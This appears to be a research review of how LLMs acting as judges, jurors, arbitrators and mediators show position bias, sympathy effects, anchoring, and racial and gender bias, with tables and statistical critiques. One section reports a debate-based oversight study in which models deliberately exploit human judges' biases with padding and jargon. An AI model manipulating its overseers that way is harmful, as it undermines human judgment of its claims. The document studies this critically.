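| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less reasoning | 11.2% | 51.3% | 8 | 5 | 19.6% |
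| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 11 | 9 | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 13.8% | 52.6% | 11 | 5 | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24.1% | 56.9% | 22 | 6 | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat | 16.4% | 53.0% | 13 | 6 | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 25.9% | 40.5% | 4 | 26 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 19.8% | 45.3% | 6 | 17 | 21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 21.6% | 40.9% | 2 | 23 | 19.6% |
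| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 23.3% | 40.9% | 3 | 24 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 27.2% | 49.6% | 15 | 16 | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 26.1% | 55.2% | 21 | 9 | 22.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 31.0% | 54.3% | 23 | 13 | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 35 | 32 | 40.3% |
| Magistral Small | 37.9% | 40.5% | 11 | 33 | 41.2% |
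| Mistral Small | 35.4% | 35.3% | 3 | 37 | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 31.0% | 57.8% | 27 | 9 | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 28.4% | 56.5% | 24 | 9 | 28.2% |

Mistral Small is tilted. Its flip rate of 0.354 and first-position share of 0.353 give:

f = (0.354 + 2 × 0.353 − 1)/2 = 0.03

s = 0.354 − 0.03 = 0.32

Nearly all of its flips therefore favored the party listed second. A party won 35% of the time when listed first and 65% when listed second, a difference of 29 percentage points. By comparison, the stronger advocate in Mistral's most lopsided pair had an advantage of about 45 points.

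GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning is mostly unstable. The same formulas give f = 0.30 and s = 0.28, so its many flips almost cancel out. It changed its verdict 67 times out of 116, which is not significantly more than coin tosses would produce. Its first-position share of 51.3% is the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Gemini changed its verdict only a fifth as often.

### How many judges favor a position

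Suttle and Lillis write that eight judges had a significant position bias. They list three that preferred the first party (Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek with reasoning and Qwen3-8B with reasoning) and five that preferred the second (Mistral, Magistral, both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-32B with reasoning). But their figures support only seven, because Gemini chose the first party 51.3% of the time, which is far from significant (p = 0.743). The mismatch may have arisen because Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro for this test.

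Even seven is probably too low. The published p-values match a test that treats the two runs of each trial as independent decisions. That test includes trials in which the same party won both runs, which provide no evidence about position and make a real lean toward one position harder to detect.

A sign test avoids this problem by counting only the flips and checking whether they favor one position more often than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning had 21 flips, 18 of which favored the second-listed party. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 670 tries, yet the published p-value is 0.057, just short of significance.

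By this test, 12 of the 20 configurations show a statistically significant lean toward the party in one position. Eight favor the second-listed party: all four Claude configurations, both versions of Qwen3-32B, Magistral and Mistral. Four favor the first: DeepSeek with reasoning, both versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning. The weaker results among the 12 are uncertain, because 20 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive even if no model were biased. The trials also drew on the same 15 cases, so they were not fully independent.

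Some of these biases also appear in the main experiment. When the advocates had seen only the facts, Magistral significantly preferred one party in eight cases, always the one listed second. Qwen3-8B with reasoning did so in 11 cases and favored the first party in nine of them. Suttle and Lillis thought that Qwen3-8B probably had a real view of those cases, partly because the party that won the actual appeal was always listed first. The reversal weakens that explanation, since the model still favored the first position when the parties changed places.

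### How much of the flipping is noise

To see how many of these flips could be noise, Suttle and Lillis compared the flip rates with how consistently each judge decided the cases without seeing any arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning, for example, gave its usual answer 92% of the time without them. Suttle and Lillis conclude that reversing the order almost always caused substantially more variation than the models showed without arguments.

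That comparison needs an adjustment because a flip involves two runs, and either one can depart from the usual answer. A judge that gives its usual answer with frequency c = 0.92 would give different answers on two unchanged runs 2c(1 − c), or 14.7%, of the time, by the earlier formula.

When c is an average over several cases, this figure is an upper limit. Suppose a judge always gives the same answer in one case and gives its usual answer 84% of the time in another, so c is 92%. Two runs would never disagree on the first case and would disagree 26.9% of the time on the second, for an average of only 13.4%.

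Noise alone could explain Gemini's flip rate of 11.2%, which is below its 14.7% limit for disagreement caused by noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so noise could cause at most 5.8% disagreement. Its flip rate was 18.1%, too high for noise to explain most of the flips. Of all 20 judges, 15 had flip rates above their limits, four of them by about two percentage points or less.

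The comparison is indirect because Suttle and Lillis measured consistency without arguments. Two opposing arguments could make a judge less certain than the facts alone, or they could settle a question it had been answering at random. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had a flip rate of 58%, above its limit of 40%, which could mean that order affected it or that the arguments made it more erratic. Rerunning the same prompts with the arguments in their original order would distinguish between these explanations.

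The direction of the flips is separate evidence, since noise should favor the two positions about equally. Magistral's flip rate of 38% is below its limit of 41%, but 33 of its 44 flips favored the second-listed party, a split that noise would rarely produce. Gemini had only 13 flips, eight favoring the first-listed party and five the second, so the trial provides no good evidence that order affected it.

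### First in one study, last in another

An earlier experiment found an advantage for the party listed last. In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) had six models predict the outcomes of Chinese civil cases. Each model first worked out the likely facts from a list of the parties' evidence, then ruled on the plaintiff's claims. When both sides had submitted evidence, the researchers listed all of one side's items first, then switched to listing the other side's first.

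On average, the models predicted that the plaintiff would lose every claim in 6.0% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and in 8.8% when the defendant's evidence did. They also predicted complete wins for the plaintiff slightly more often when the plaintiff's evidence came last (19.2% against 17.5%). The researchers conclude that the models favored the party whose evidence came last.

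Claude 3.5 accounts for nearly all of the change in predicted losses. It predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff in 1.8% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and in 18.4% when the defendant's did. The average for the other five models barely changed, from 6.8% to 6.9%. The courts had rejected every claim in 17.2% of these cases, so Claude was closer to the true rate when the defendant's evidence came last, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 50%. The order that favored defendants appears to have offset Claude's reluctance to rule against plaintiffs.

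Studies of LLM judges that compare chatbot answers often find the opposite bias, toward the first answer. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of such judges in several languages, the judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in both orders in 4.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, which is older and smaller than the Qwen models that Suttle and Lillis tested, had the strongest preference for the first answer.

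Differences between models explain some of the disagreement between studies. Suttle and Lillis gave every judge the same prompts, yet the Claude models leaned toward the second party and Qwen3-8B toward the first. Models from the same family can also differ, since Qwen3-32B leaned the opposite way from Qwen3-8B. The Claude models were more consistent. An older version, Claude 3.5, favored the last party's evidence in the Chinese cases, and all four newer configurations favored the second party in the appeals. This may be a coincidence, because the two tasks are different and the older result comes from only one model.

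The size of the position bias also depends on the prompt and the question. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured position bias in Google's Gemma 4 under ten conditions that varied the prompt's heading, wording and cues. The model favored the first position in all ten, but the effect was about five times as large in one condition as in another. In *PRIMEAPE*, the average preference for the first answer was more than three times as strong when judges rated relevance as when they rated naturalness.

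None of these studies establishes why a particular model prefers one position. Liu, Tong and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text affects how the model processes the rest, but they did not test this. An average over several models can be misleading because opposite leans cancel out and a single model with a strong lean can dominate. An arbitration service would get a reliable figure only by testing its own model and prompt on the type of dispute it handles.

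### When the parties answer each other

The experiments described so far reverse the order of finished texts. In a live exchange, the first speaker can also influence what the others say. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied this in *When Order Matters*, using debates among "agents", language models that take turns answering a question and can read one another's replies.

Each debate had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models answered multiple-choice questions from four reasoning tests, including graduate-level science and algebra, and spoke in a fixed order for four rounds. The majority answer in the last round decided the result. The researchers used 798 questions and ten combinations of models, and ran every debate once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

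To measure influence, the researchers first asked each model for its answer alone. They then looked only at questions on which the two models started with different answers and the debate ended with one of those answers. The stronger model's answer prevailed in 79.84% of these cases when that model spoke first and in 58.83% when it spoke last. Speaking first roughly doubled the weaker model's chance of prevailing, from 20% to 41%.

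The debates were also slightly less accurate when the stronger model spoke last (66.43% of answers correct) than when it spoke first (68.78%). In both orders, they were more accurate than the stronger model alone (62.32%). Its loss of influence therefore affected the group's accuracy less than one might expect from the 21-point difference.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speaking first between two equal parties. When the stronger model spoke last, it had already read two replies from copies of the same weaker model, and those replies would often have agreed. Some of the 21 points may come from majority pressure. The experiment also had no separate judge, so it shows how speakers influence one another but didn't test how they would influence an arbitrator.

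Xu and colleagues used personality prompts to try to reduce the disadvantage of speaking last. Instructing the stronger model to be less agreeable, and so quicker to resist the others' views, raised its influence by 9.55 percentage points, a little under half of what it had lost, and raised the debate's accuracy by 1.64 points. Instructing it to be more agreeable lowered its influence and reduced accuracy by 5.13 points. Prompts that made the models more or less extraverted changed the length of their replies but had no consistent effect on influence.

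Giving the stronger model more influence did not always improve the answers. When the researchers made the stronger model less agreeable and the weaker ones more agreeable, the stronger model's influence rose to 71.43%, but the debates were less accurate than when the researchers changed only the stronger model. The weaker models seem to have made useful points but dropped them too easily.

The basic problem with using this method to remedy tilt is that an arbitrator doesn't know in advance which party deserves to win. The researchers knew from separate tests which model was stronger, so they could give it a compensating advantage. Making the second speaker more stubborn in every dispute might offset an average first-speaker advantage, but it would also help second speakers with weak cases.

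An early advantage may also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. In debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, the agents' early attitudes moved to the right when the Republican spoke first and to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were generally the same whether a neutral or a partisan agent had spoken first. However, these agents were stating opinions and did not have to agree on an answer.

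Speaking first and being listed first can have opposite effects. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that collected agents' views independently, then varied the order in which the agents read them before updating their answers. Views placed later had more influence. In an arbitration, a claimant who speaks first could shape what the respondent talks about, while an arbitrator model that reads the transcript could still favor the party whose statement comes last.

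### Human judges and the first speaker

People may be just as susceptible to order. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The participants read the speeches but not the story, and chose the accusation they believed.

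Participants were right 63% of the time when the speaker who accused the culprit went first and 41% when that speaker went second. Most of the debates included a deliberate attempt to exploit a bias, such as padding one side's speeches or filling them with jargon. In the 72 judgments of debates without such manipulation, the difference was larger, at 75% and 32%. In those judgments, participants chose the first speaker 75% of the time when that speaker was right and 68% when that speaker was wrong.

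These figures probably overstate what the study can establish about order. The researchers used four stories and kept the speaking order fixed in each. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two and second in the other two. The study therefore compares different stories rather than the same story with the order swapped.

The stories also seem to have differed in difficulty. Among participants who explained their choices, accuracy ranged from 72% for the easiest story to 29% for the hardest. If the culprit's accuser spoke first in the easier stories, part or all of the 22-point difference could come from the stories themselves. Running each story in both orders would have ruled this out. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues instead balanced two stories against two others, which cannot rule it out, although they write that it does.

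*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that human judges and GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, had similar levels of position bias. The human bias was higher when the judges had to choose between two answers without reading a debate. Replacing a model with a person might therefore not remove the effect of order.

### First offers and model mediators

The equivalent concern in mediation is that the first account or offer sets the terms of the settlement. Cobb and Rifkin argued that the first story often does this in human mediation. No published experiment appears to have tested this effect in a model mediator by giving it the same dispute twice and changing which party's account or offer comes first. The available evidence comes from models that bargain directly with each other, judge answers or try to serve two opposing roles.

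Models seem to anchor on opening prices when they bargain, meaning that the first number pulls later judgments toward it. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), GPT-4 played both seller and buyer in 100 games, and the seller always made the first proposal. The opening and final prices had a correlation of 0.716, where 1 would mean they always ranked in the same order. The buyer and seller often proposed a price close to the midpoint of the last two offers, which would carry the influence of a high opening price through to the end.

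The correlation between opening price and outcome may not be causal, because the models chose their own opening prices. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) fixed the starting price in negotiations over a camera at either $550 or $520 and let the buyer make the first offer in some of them. The average price was lower when the buyer opened than when the seller did, which suggests an advantage to moving first.

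The size of the effect may depend on which party makes the first offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared 1,080 supply negotiations opened by the buyer with 1,080 opened by the seller. Final quantities and payments were more closely related to the opening offer when the buyer made it. The seller's opening offers influenced the final terms but did not determine them.

Anchoring also affects models that evaluate other people's work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight LLM judges scored texts with and without information about an earlier evaluation. Seven gave significantly lower scores when the prompt included that information, with effects ranging from very small to fairly large. A mediator that reads one party's demand before forming its own view could be influenced in the same way, although a demand obviously comes from an interested party, whereas an earlier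 score looks like an independent assessment.

A mediator could also reward an extreme opening offer without favoring whoever speaks first. Suppose a mediator always proposes the midpoint between the two parties' figures. If the decorator asks for $2,000 and the customer offers $1,000, it proposes $1,500 regardless of who goes first. If the decorator asks for $2,600 instead, the proposal rises to $1,800, although the merits haven't changed. An experimenter would have to vary the order and size of the offers separately to tell the two effects apart.

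*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026), the closest test of order in a model that has to serve two sides, found that the order of the roles had little effect and mattered much less than what the roles were. The study gave five small and mid-sized models prompts that assigned them two opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. The models answered 20 questions for each of eight pairs of roles, with the roles in both orders, and a separate model rated which role each answer favored.

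The models nevertheless tended to favor buyers over sellers. In the buyer-seller tasks, 48% of answers took the buyer's side and 14% took the seller's. Even among the answers that the separate model classed as compromises, 62% leaned toward the buyer and 30% were in the middle. A mediator with the same tendency could propose similar terms whichever party came first and still give the buyer the better deal.

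## Whether a sympathetic party gets a better decision

A party's personal story can influence a decision even when it has no bearing on the law. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) found this in US federal judges in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*. They gave each judge 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered appeal from a real international war crimes tribunal case. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with an earlier ruling. Each judge saw only one of the four resulting versions.

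*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. Sympathy for the defendant affected the judges' decisions, but an earlier ruling had no detectable effect on them. The students followed the ruling and not their sympathies. Law professors had predicted that the ruling would matter more than the defendant's character.

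The experiment had only 31 judges, so splitting them by either factor leaves about 15 in each group. With groups that small, a difference usually has to reach about 35 percentage points to be statistically significant. The measured effect of sympathy must therefore have been large, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the earlier ruling.

### GPT-4o decides the war crimes appeal

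In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, again varying how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed and which side precedent favored. The model read the facts, both sides' briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. Precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy did not, as with the students but not the judges. Posner and Saran call it a "formalist" judge, one that applies legal rules without regard to other considerations.

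Mousicos (2025) reports in the news article *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students did in 85%. The article's 65% figure for the judges is how often sympathy swayed them, so it can't be compared with the other two.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, explained legal realism (the theory that judges respond to social and emotional considerations as well as legal rules), and told it directly to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, the model acknowledged the sympathetic details but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of the study reports "little success" with these prompts,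 and the revised abstract reports no success.

The model's written reasons are weak evidence of why it decided as it did. Posner warned in a 2026 lecture, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the reasons a model gives may not be what actually drove its decisions. The better evidence is that the decisions did not depend on which defendant the model read about.

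Repeating the appeal many times gives a more precise estimate of how GPT-4o handles that appeal, but doesn't show how it handles other appeals. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides broader evidence from six experiments with short written cases and about 50,000 decisions. It compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored what would be just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. The human participants balanced the two.

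Katz and Zamir found that telling the models to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. How much sympathy affects a model's decision therefore depends partly on its instructions. An arbitration agreement that requires a model to decide by "fairness" instead of law could lead to a different award on the same facts.

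### Whether judges should ignore sympathy

Posner and Saran argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, and they reason that it must be the worse judge unless students are better judges than professionals.

That argument holds only if responding to sympathy is part of what makes experienced judges better than students. Experience could instead improve other skills, such as assessing witnesses or managing a trial, while leaving judges just as prone to favor a likable defendant. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it can show that the judges departed from precedent but not that their departures led to fairer results.

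Judges may also be wrong about how they decide cases. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) is a conversation about the experiment. In it, Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, says she would "hold my nose" and follow the law even if it forced her to set a bad precedent, though she adds that bankruptcy judges have some limited power to do what is equitable. The 31 judges may have described their work similarly. Posner argues that language models learn law mainly from the reasons published in judicial opinions, which are the official account of how judges decide, and so reproduce that account more faithfully than the judges who wrote it.

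The case for sympathy is weaker in arbitration between private parties than in criminal sentencing. A lenient criminal sentence works against the state or the public interest. If an arbitrator awards the decorator an extra $300 because he has had a hard year, the customer has to pay it. Under the usual rules, she agreed to a decision on the merits, which don't include his hard year.

### A car accident with two sympathetic parties

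A later experiment used a civil dispute, which is closer to arbitration. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, where the parties lived, and whether the sympathetic party was the plaintiff or the defendant.

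The correct answer also depended on which state the judge was supposed to sit in. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a more flexible standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experiment could therefore test whether a rule constrains judges more than a standard does.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a post published by Lutzi (2023), they add that the judges leaned somewhat toward the plaintiff, and that those who were meant to apply the flexible standard often followed the place-of-accident rule. With about 30 judges on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a sympathy effect of less than 25 percentage points. But the result does mean that the strong effect in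 the war crimes appeal can't be taken as typical of how federal judges treat private parties.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the model reached the legally correct answer every time. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. If a model makes no errors whichever party is sympathetic, sympathy can't have changed its decisions.

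*Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, as the original experiment did. That makes sense for Wyoming's rule, but South Dakota's standard gives judges some discretion, so a judge who reached a different answer there may have been using that discretion. The perfect score also limits what the experiment can show about tilt, because a model that follows the law when the answer is obvious might still favor the sympathetic party when the law allows either result. Both original experiments were public before OpenAI released these models, so the models may have learned about the cases in training.

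### Race, allegations and delay before a mock jury

Studies of models acting as jurors are less reassuring. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, repeated a mock-jury experiment about an alleged sexual assault with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original jurors, as *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* notes, were 752 university students. The researchers varied four facts:

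- the defendant's race (Black or White)
- his social status (low or high)
- the number of allegations against him (one or five)
- the delay before the accuser reported the assault (5, 20 or 35 years)

These combine into 24 versions of the case. Each model judged every version 32 times, in separate sessions, for a total of 2,304 responses. Each time, it gave a verdict and rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100.

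The models, like the students, were harsher on White defendants than on Black ones. They also gave higher guilt ratings when there were five allegations instead of one and when the delay was shorter, though the length of the delay had made little difference to the students.

Only the effect of the defendant's race is plainly a bias, because race is no evidence of what he did. A model that takes multiple accusations or a long delay into account could be reasoning about the evidence. Several independent accusations could be evidence of guilt, although most legal systems restrict the use of past allegations because they can prejudice a jury. A long delay can make memories less reliable, but victims of sexual assault also have many reasons to wait.

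Sun and colleagues also asked the models questions meant to explain the race effect. The answers suggested that it came partly from stereotypes about which race commits which crime, and partly from the "black sheep effect", people's tendency to judge an offender from their own group more harshly than an outsider. The second explanation is hard to apply to a language model, which has no race. Models may have learned the pattern from human-written text. Their answers to the follow-up questions may come from the same text and not show how they reached the verdict.

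The direction of the racial bias may depend on whether a prompt states a defendant's race or only suggests it. Sun and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in which models convicted speakers of African American English more often, and recommended harsher punishments for them, than speakers of standard American English. Those prompts did not mention race. Developers have trained models to avoid open discrimination, and this training could make models cautious when a prompt names a defendant's race but leave them biased when only dialect suggests it. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different models and cases.

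### Sentences in 1,100 Chinese cases

One invented assault case can't show how common such biases are. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 1,100 documents from real Chinese criminal cases. They compiled a list of 65 features that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity and education, the victim's characteristics, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each feature, they changed only the relevant words in the case, which produced 177,100 versions.

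The researchers excluded cases from a comparison when the feature being tested was legally relevant to the crime. For example, they did not test the effect of a defendant's occupation in bribery cases, where holding public office can matter.

The main outcome was the length of the prison sentence in months. Hu and colleagues measured bias by comparing versions of the same case and estimating how much each feature changed the logarithm of the sentence length. For example, a hypothetical coefficient of 0.05 for male defendants would mean that men received sentences about 5% longer than women in otherwise identical cases, or one extra month on a 20-month sentence. Sentence length can reveal a bias too small to change the verdict.

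The researchers found bias in all the models, and it was stronger for demographic features than for others. Features of the court procedure had slightly more influence than those of the crime and the people involved in it. Newer models were not significantly fairer, and neither a model's size nor its country of origin predicted how biased it was.

The study also measured inconsistency, which is how often a sentence changed at all when a feature changed. The more inconsistent models tended to show less bias, much as noise can weaken a position bias. More troublingly, models whose sentences were closer to the real ones showed more bias, possibly because the real sentences are biased and a model that predicts them well reproduces those biases.

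Testing 65 features in 16 models takes more than 1,000 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about 50 false positives at the 5% level. Hu and colleagues used additional statistical tests to address this. But with so many near-identical cases, even a bias too small to matter much to a defendant can be statistically significant, so the number of biased features doesn't show how much the biases change prison sentences.

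### When the defendant speaks

A sympathetic plea can also backfire. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models judge 500 invented US criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Each model played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and each case had two possible defendants, only one of whom fitted a common stereotype. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design described would produce 480,000.

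GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practicing lawyer reviewed them. The cases were meant to be debatable, and on average the most common verdict accounted for only 64.5% of decisions. All 960 decisions agreed in just three cases. A human expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crime) so that Wu could measure how much the statement changed a juror's verdict.

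The table gives the results for eight of the models. A positive change means that verdicts became harsher after the statement.

| Model | Average change in severity | Harsher verdicts | More lenient verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.55 | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| Grok-4.3 | −0.31 | 12.2% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.05 | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.11 | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.24 | 11.5% | 7.7% |
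| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.28 | 14.3% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.39 | 13.7% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 | +0.59 | 18.9% | 11.2% |

Fifteen of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average in response to the plea, but most of the changes were small. Across all 20, the plea led to a harsher verdict 12.3% of the time and a more lenient one 11.7% of the time, and average severity rose by only 0.11 points out of 15. Some of these changes are probably noise. The differences between models matter more, since the same plea made Gemini 3 Flash noticeably more lenient and Qwen3 noticeably harsher.

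Wu suggests that the model jurors may take an emotional appeal as a sign of guilt or inconsistency, as human jurors sometimes do. The content of the statements could also explain the result. In one case, a woman's partner dies of a stab wound during a fight in her apartment, and the evidence includes her fingerprints on the knife. Her statement appeals for sympathy, but it also says that he came at her with a bottle and that she reacted. This supports self-defense but also confirms that she stabbed him. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole statement, not just the appeal for sympathy.

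The match between juror and defendant had a clearer effect. Simulated jurors were generally more lenient toward defendants with backgrounds like their own and harsher toward those with opposite backgrounds, and Wu found that this mattered more than any other single factor. The juror's political views also strongly affected how harsh the juror was. These biases may come from the characters assigned in the prompts, so they don't show that a model without such a character would favor anyone. But they are a reason not to give a model arbitrator a personal background.

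### Why the studies disagree

The clarity of the law is the most obvious difference between the studies. GPT-5 had a choice-of-law question with a correct answer, while Wu's jurors had to decide what happened in cases designed to be uncertain. A model may ignore irrelevant details when it has a rule to apply. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* describes the precedent in the war crimes appeal as weak, and GPT-4o followed it anyway. Perhaps any authority on the point is enough to guide a model's decision, and a model has none when it weighs the evidence in an assault case or chooses between 20 and 21 months in prison.

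The number of cases also matters, because small effects are easier to detect in a larger sample. *Judge AI* found no sympathy effect in one appeal, while *LLMs on Trial* found biases across 1,100 cases. But Sun and colleagues found racial bias using only one case, helped by a 100-point scale that could record a change in how guilty the defendant seemed even when the verdict stayed the same.

A model may also be more inclined to cite rules when it plays a judge and to react as a layperson would when it plays a juror. Again, this explains only some of the results, since the models in *LLMs on Trial* sentenced defendants, which is a judge's job.

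The studies also varied different details about the parties. A sympathetic portrayal is easy to recognize as an appeal to emotion, and GPT-4o labeled it irrelevant. A defendant's education or ethnicity looks like an ordinary case detail, and a model could respond to it without mentioning it. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give one model several versions of the same dispute, changing only the model's role, the clarity of the law or the type of personal detail.

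### From defendants to disputants

Nearly all of this evidence comes from criminal cases, where the state prosecutes and the defendant is the only party with a life story. An experimenter can make the defendant more or less sympathetic but can't give the same story to the prosecution. In a private dispute, both parties may deserve sympathy, or one may be a company.

The standard of proof also differs between criminal trials and most civil disputes. The models in the mock-jury study gave an average guilt rating of 63.56 but returned guilty verdicts 21% of the time. The human jurors gave a lower average rating, 58.82, but convicted 49% of the time. The models seem to have applied a higher threshold for conviction, which would keep many small shifts in their ratings from changing the verdict. In most civil disputes, the party with the burden of proof only has to show that its account is more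 likely than not, so a few points of bias could decide a case in which the two accounts seem about equally likely.

A claimant who presents herself as a victim might gain more from a model than from a person. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for the "virtuous victim effect", the tendency to see someone as more moral because another person has wronged them. The effect was larger in the models than in people. The halo effect, in which one good quality improves the overall impression of a person, was slightly smaller in the models, and much smaller when the quality was an impressive credential. Seeing a party as more moral could make her account more believable when the evidence is one person's word against another's, though it is not the same as ruling for her.

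The car accident case comes closest to a test of sympathy between private parties, because it gave the advantage to the plaintiff in some versions and the defendant in others. An experimenter could do the same with a dispute about facts, such as the painting dispute. The decorator could be caring for a sick child in one version and the customer in the other, and the photographs could be too blurred to show whether the paint had peeled.

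## Who gets the blame in personal conflicts

Unlike criminal cases, quarrels between partners, relatives and friends have two private parties, whose traits an experimenter can swap. Researchers often take these quarrels from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users vote, usually for "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole", so each story comes with a human verdict.

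*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 of these stories to test whether models blame men and women differently. The effect is named after a finding in social psychology that people tend to rate women more favorably than men on social and moral qualities. Most tests of gender bias in models look for hostility or crude stereotypes and could easily miss a bias that seems kind.

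### One story in four versions

Sharma and colleagues kept only stories in which the narrator had a single opponent, both people's genders were stated, and at least 70% of the voters agreed. GPT-4o then rewrote each story for all four combinations of male or female narrator and opponent.

In one story, the narrator is a 28-year-old man whose boyfriend takes out his contact lenses and drops them wherever he is. The narrator keeps finding them dried onto the floor and the sheets. He now drops each dried lens back on his boyfriend, who calls this immature. In the other versions, the couple is a man and his girlfriend, a woman and her boyfriend, or a woman and her girlfriend.

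The researchers told GPT-4o to make as few changes as possible when swapping genders. It could change the two people's pronouns and words such as "boyfriend" or "sister", but had to leave bystanders unchanged. If the narrator's gender changed, a spouse who was not the opponent changed too, so that a straight couple stayed straight. A pregnancy moved to whichever partner was a woman, along with any complaints about back pain. If a conflict made sense for only one gender, GPT-4o had to reject the swap.

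Paid annotators read 100 of the rewritten stories, rated them 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness and found 97% of them internally consistent. The researchers audited 50 stories themselves and found that the opponent had the intended gender in all of them and the narrator did in 92%.

Four models judged every version: GPT-5 mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-32B and a Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ("DeepSeek" below). None was among the strongest models available in 2026. Each judged the narrator "at fault" or "not at fault" and gave a one-sentence reason. "At fault" meant that the narrator was solely to blame or shared the blame with everyone else, and "not at fault" covered all other cases. The models did not rule on the opponent.

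The table uses the lens story to illustrate the four versions. The percentages show how often each model blamed the narrator across all the stories.

| Narrator | Opponent | In the lens story | DeepSeek | GPT-5 mini | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | A man and his boyfriend | 3% | 14% | 7% | 20% |
| Man | Woman | A man and his girlfriend | 6% | 23% | 11% | 30% |
| Woman | Man | A woman and her boyfriend | 2% | 13% | 6% | 20% |
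| Woman | Woman | A woman and her girlfriend | 5% | 21% | 10% | 29% |

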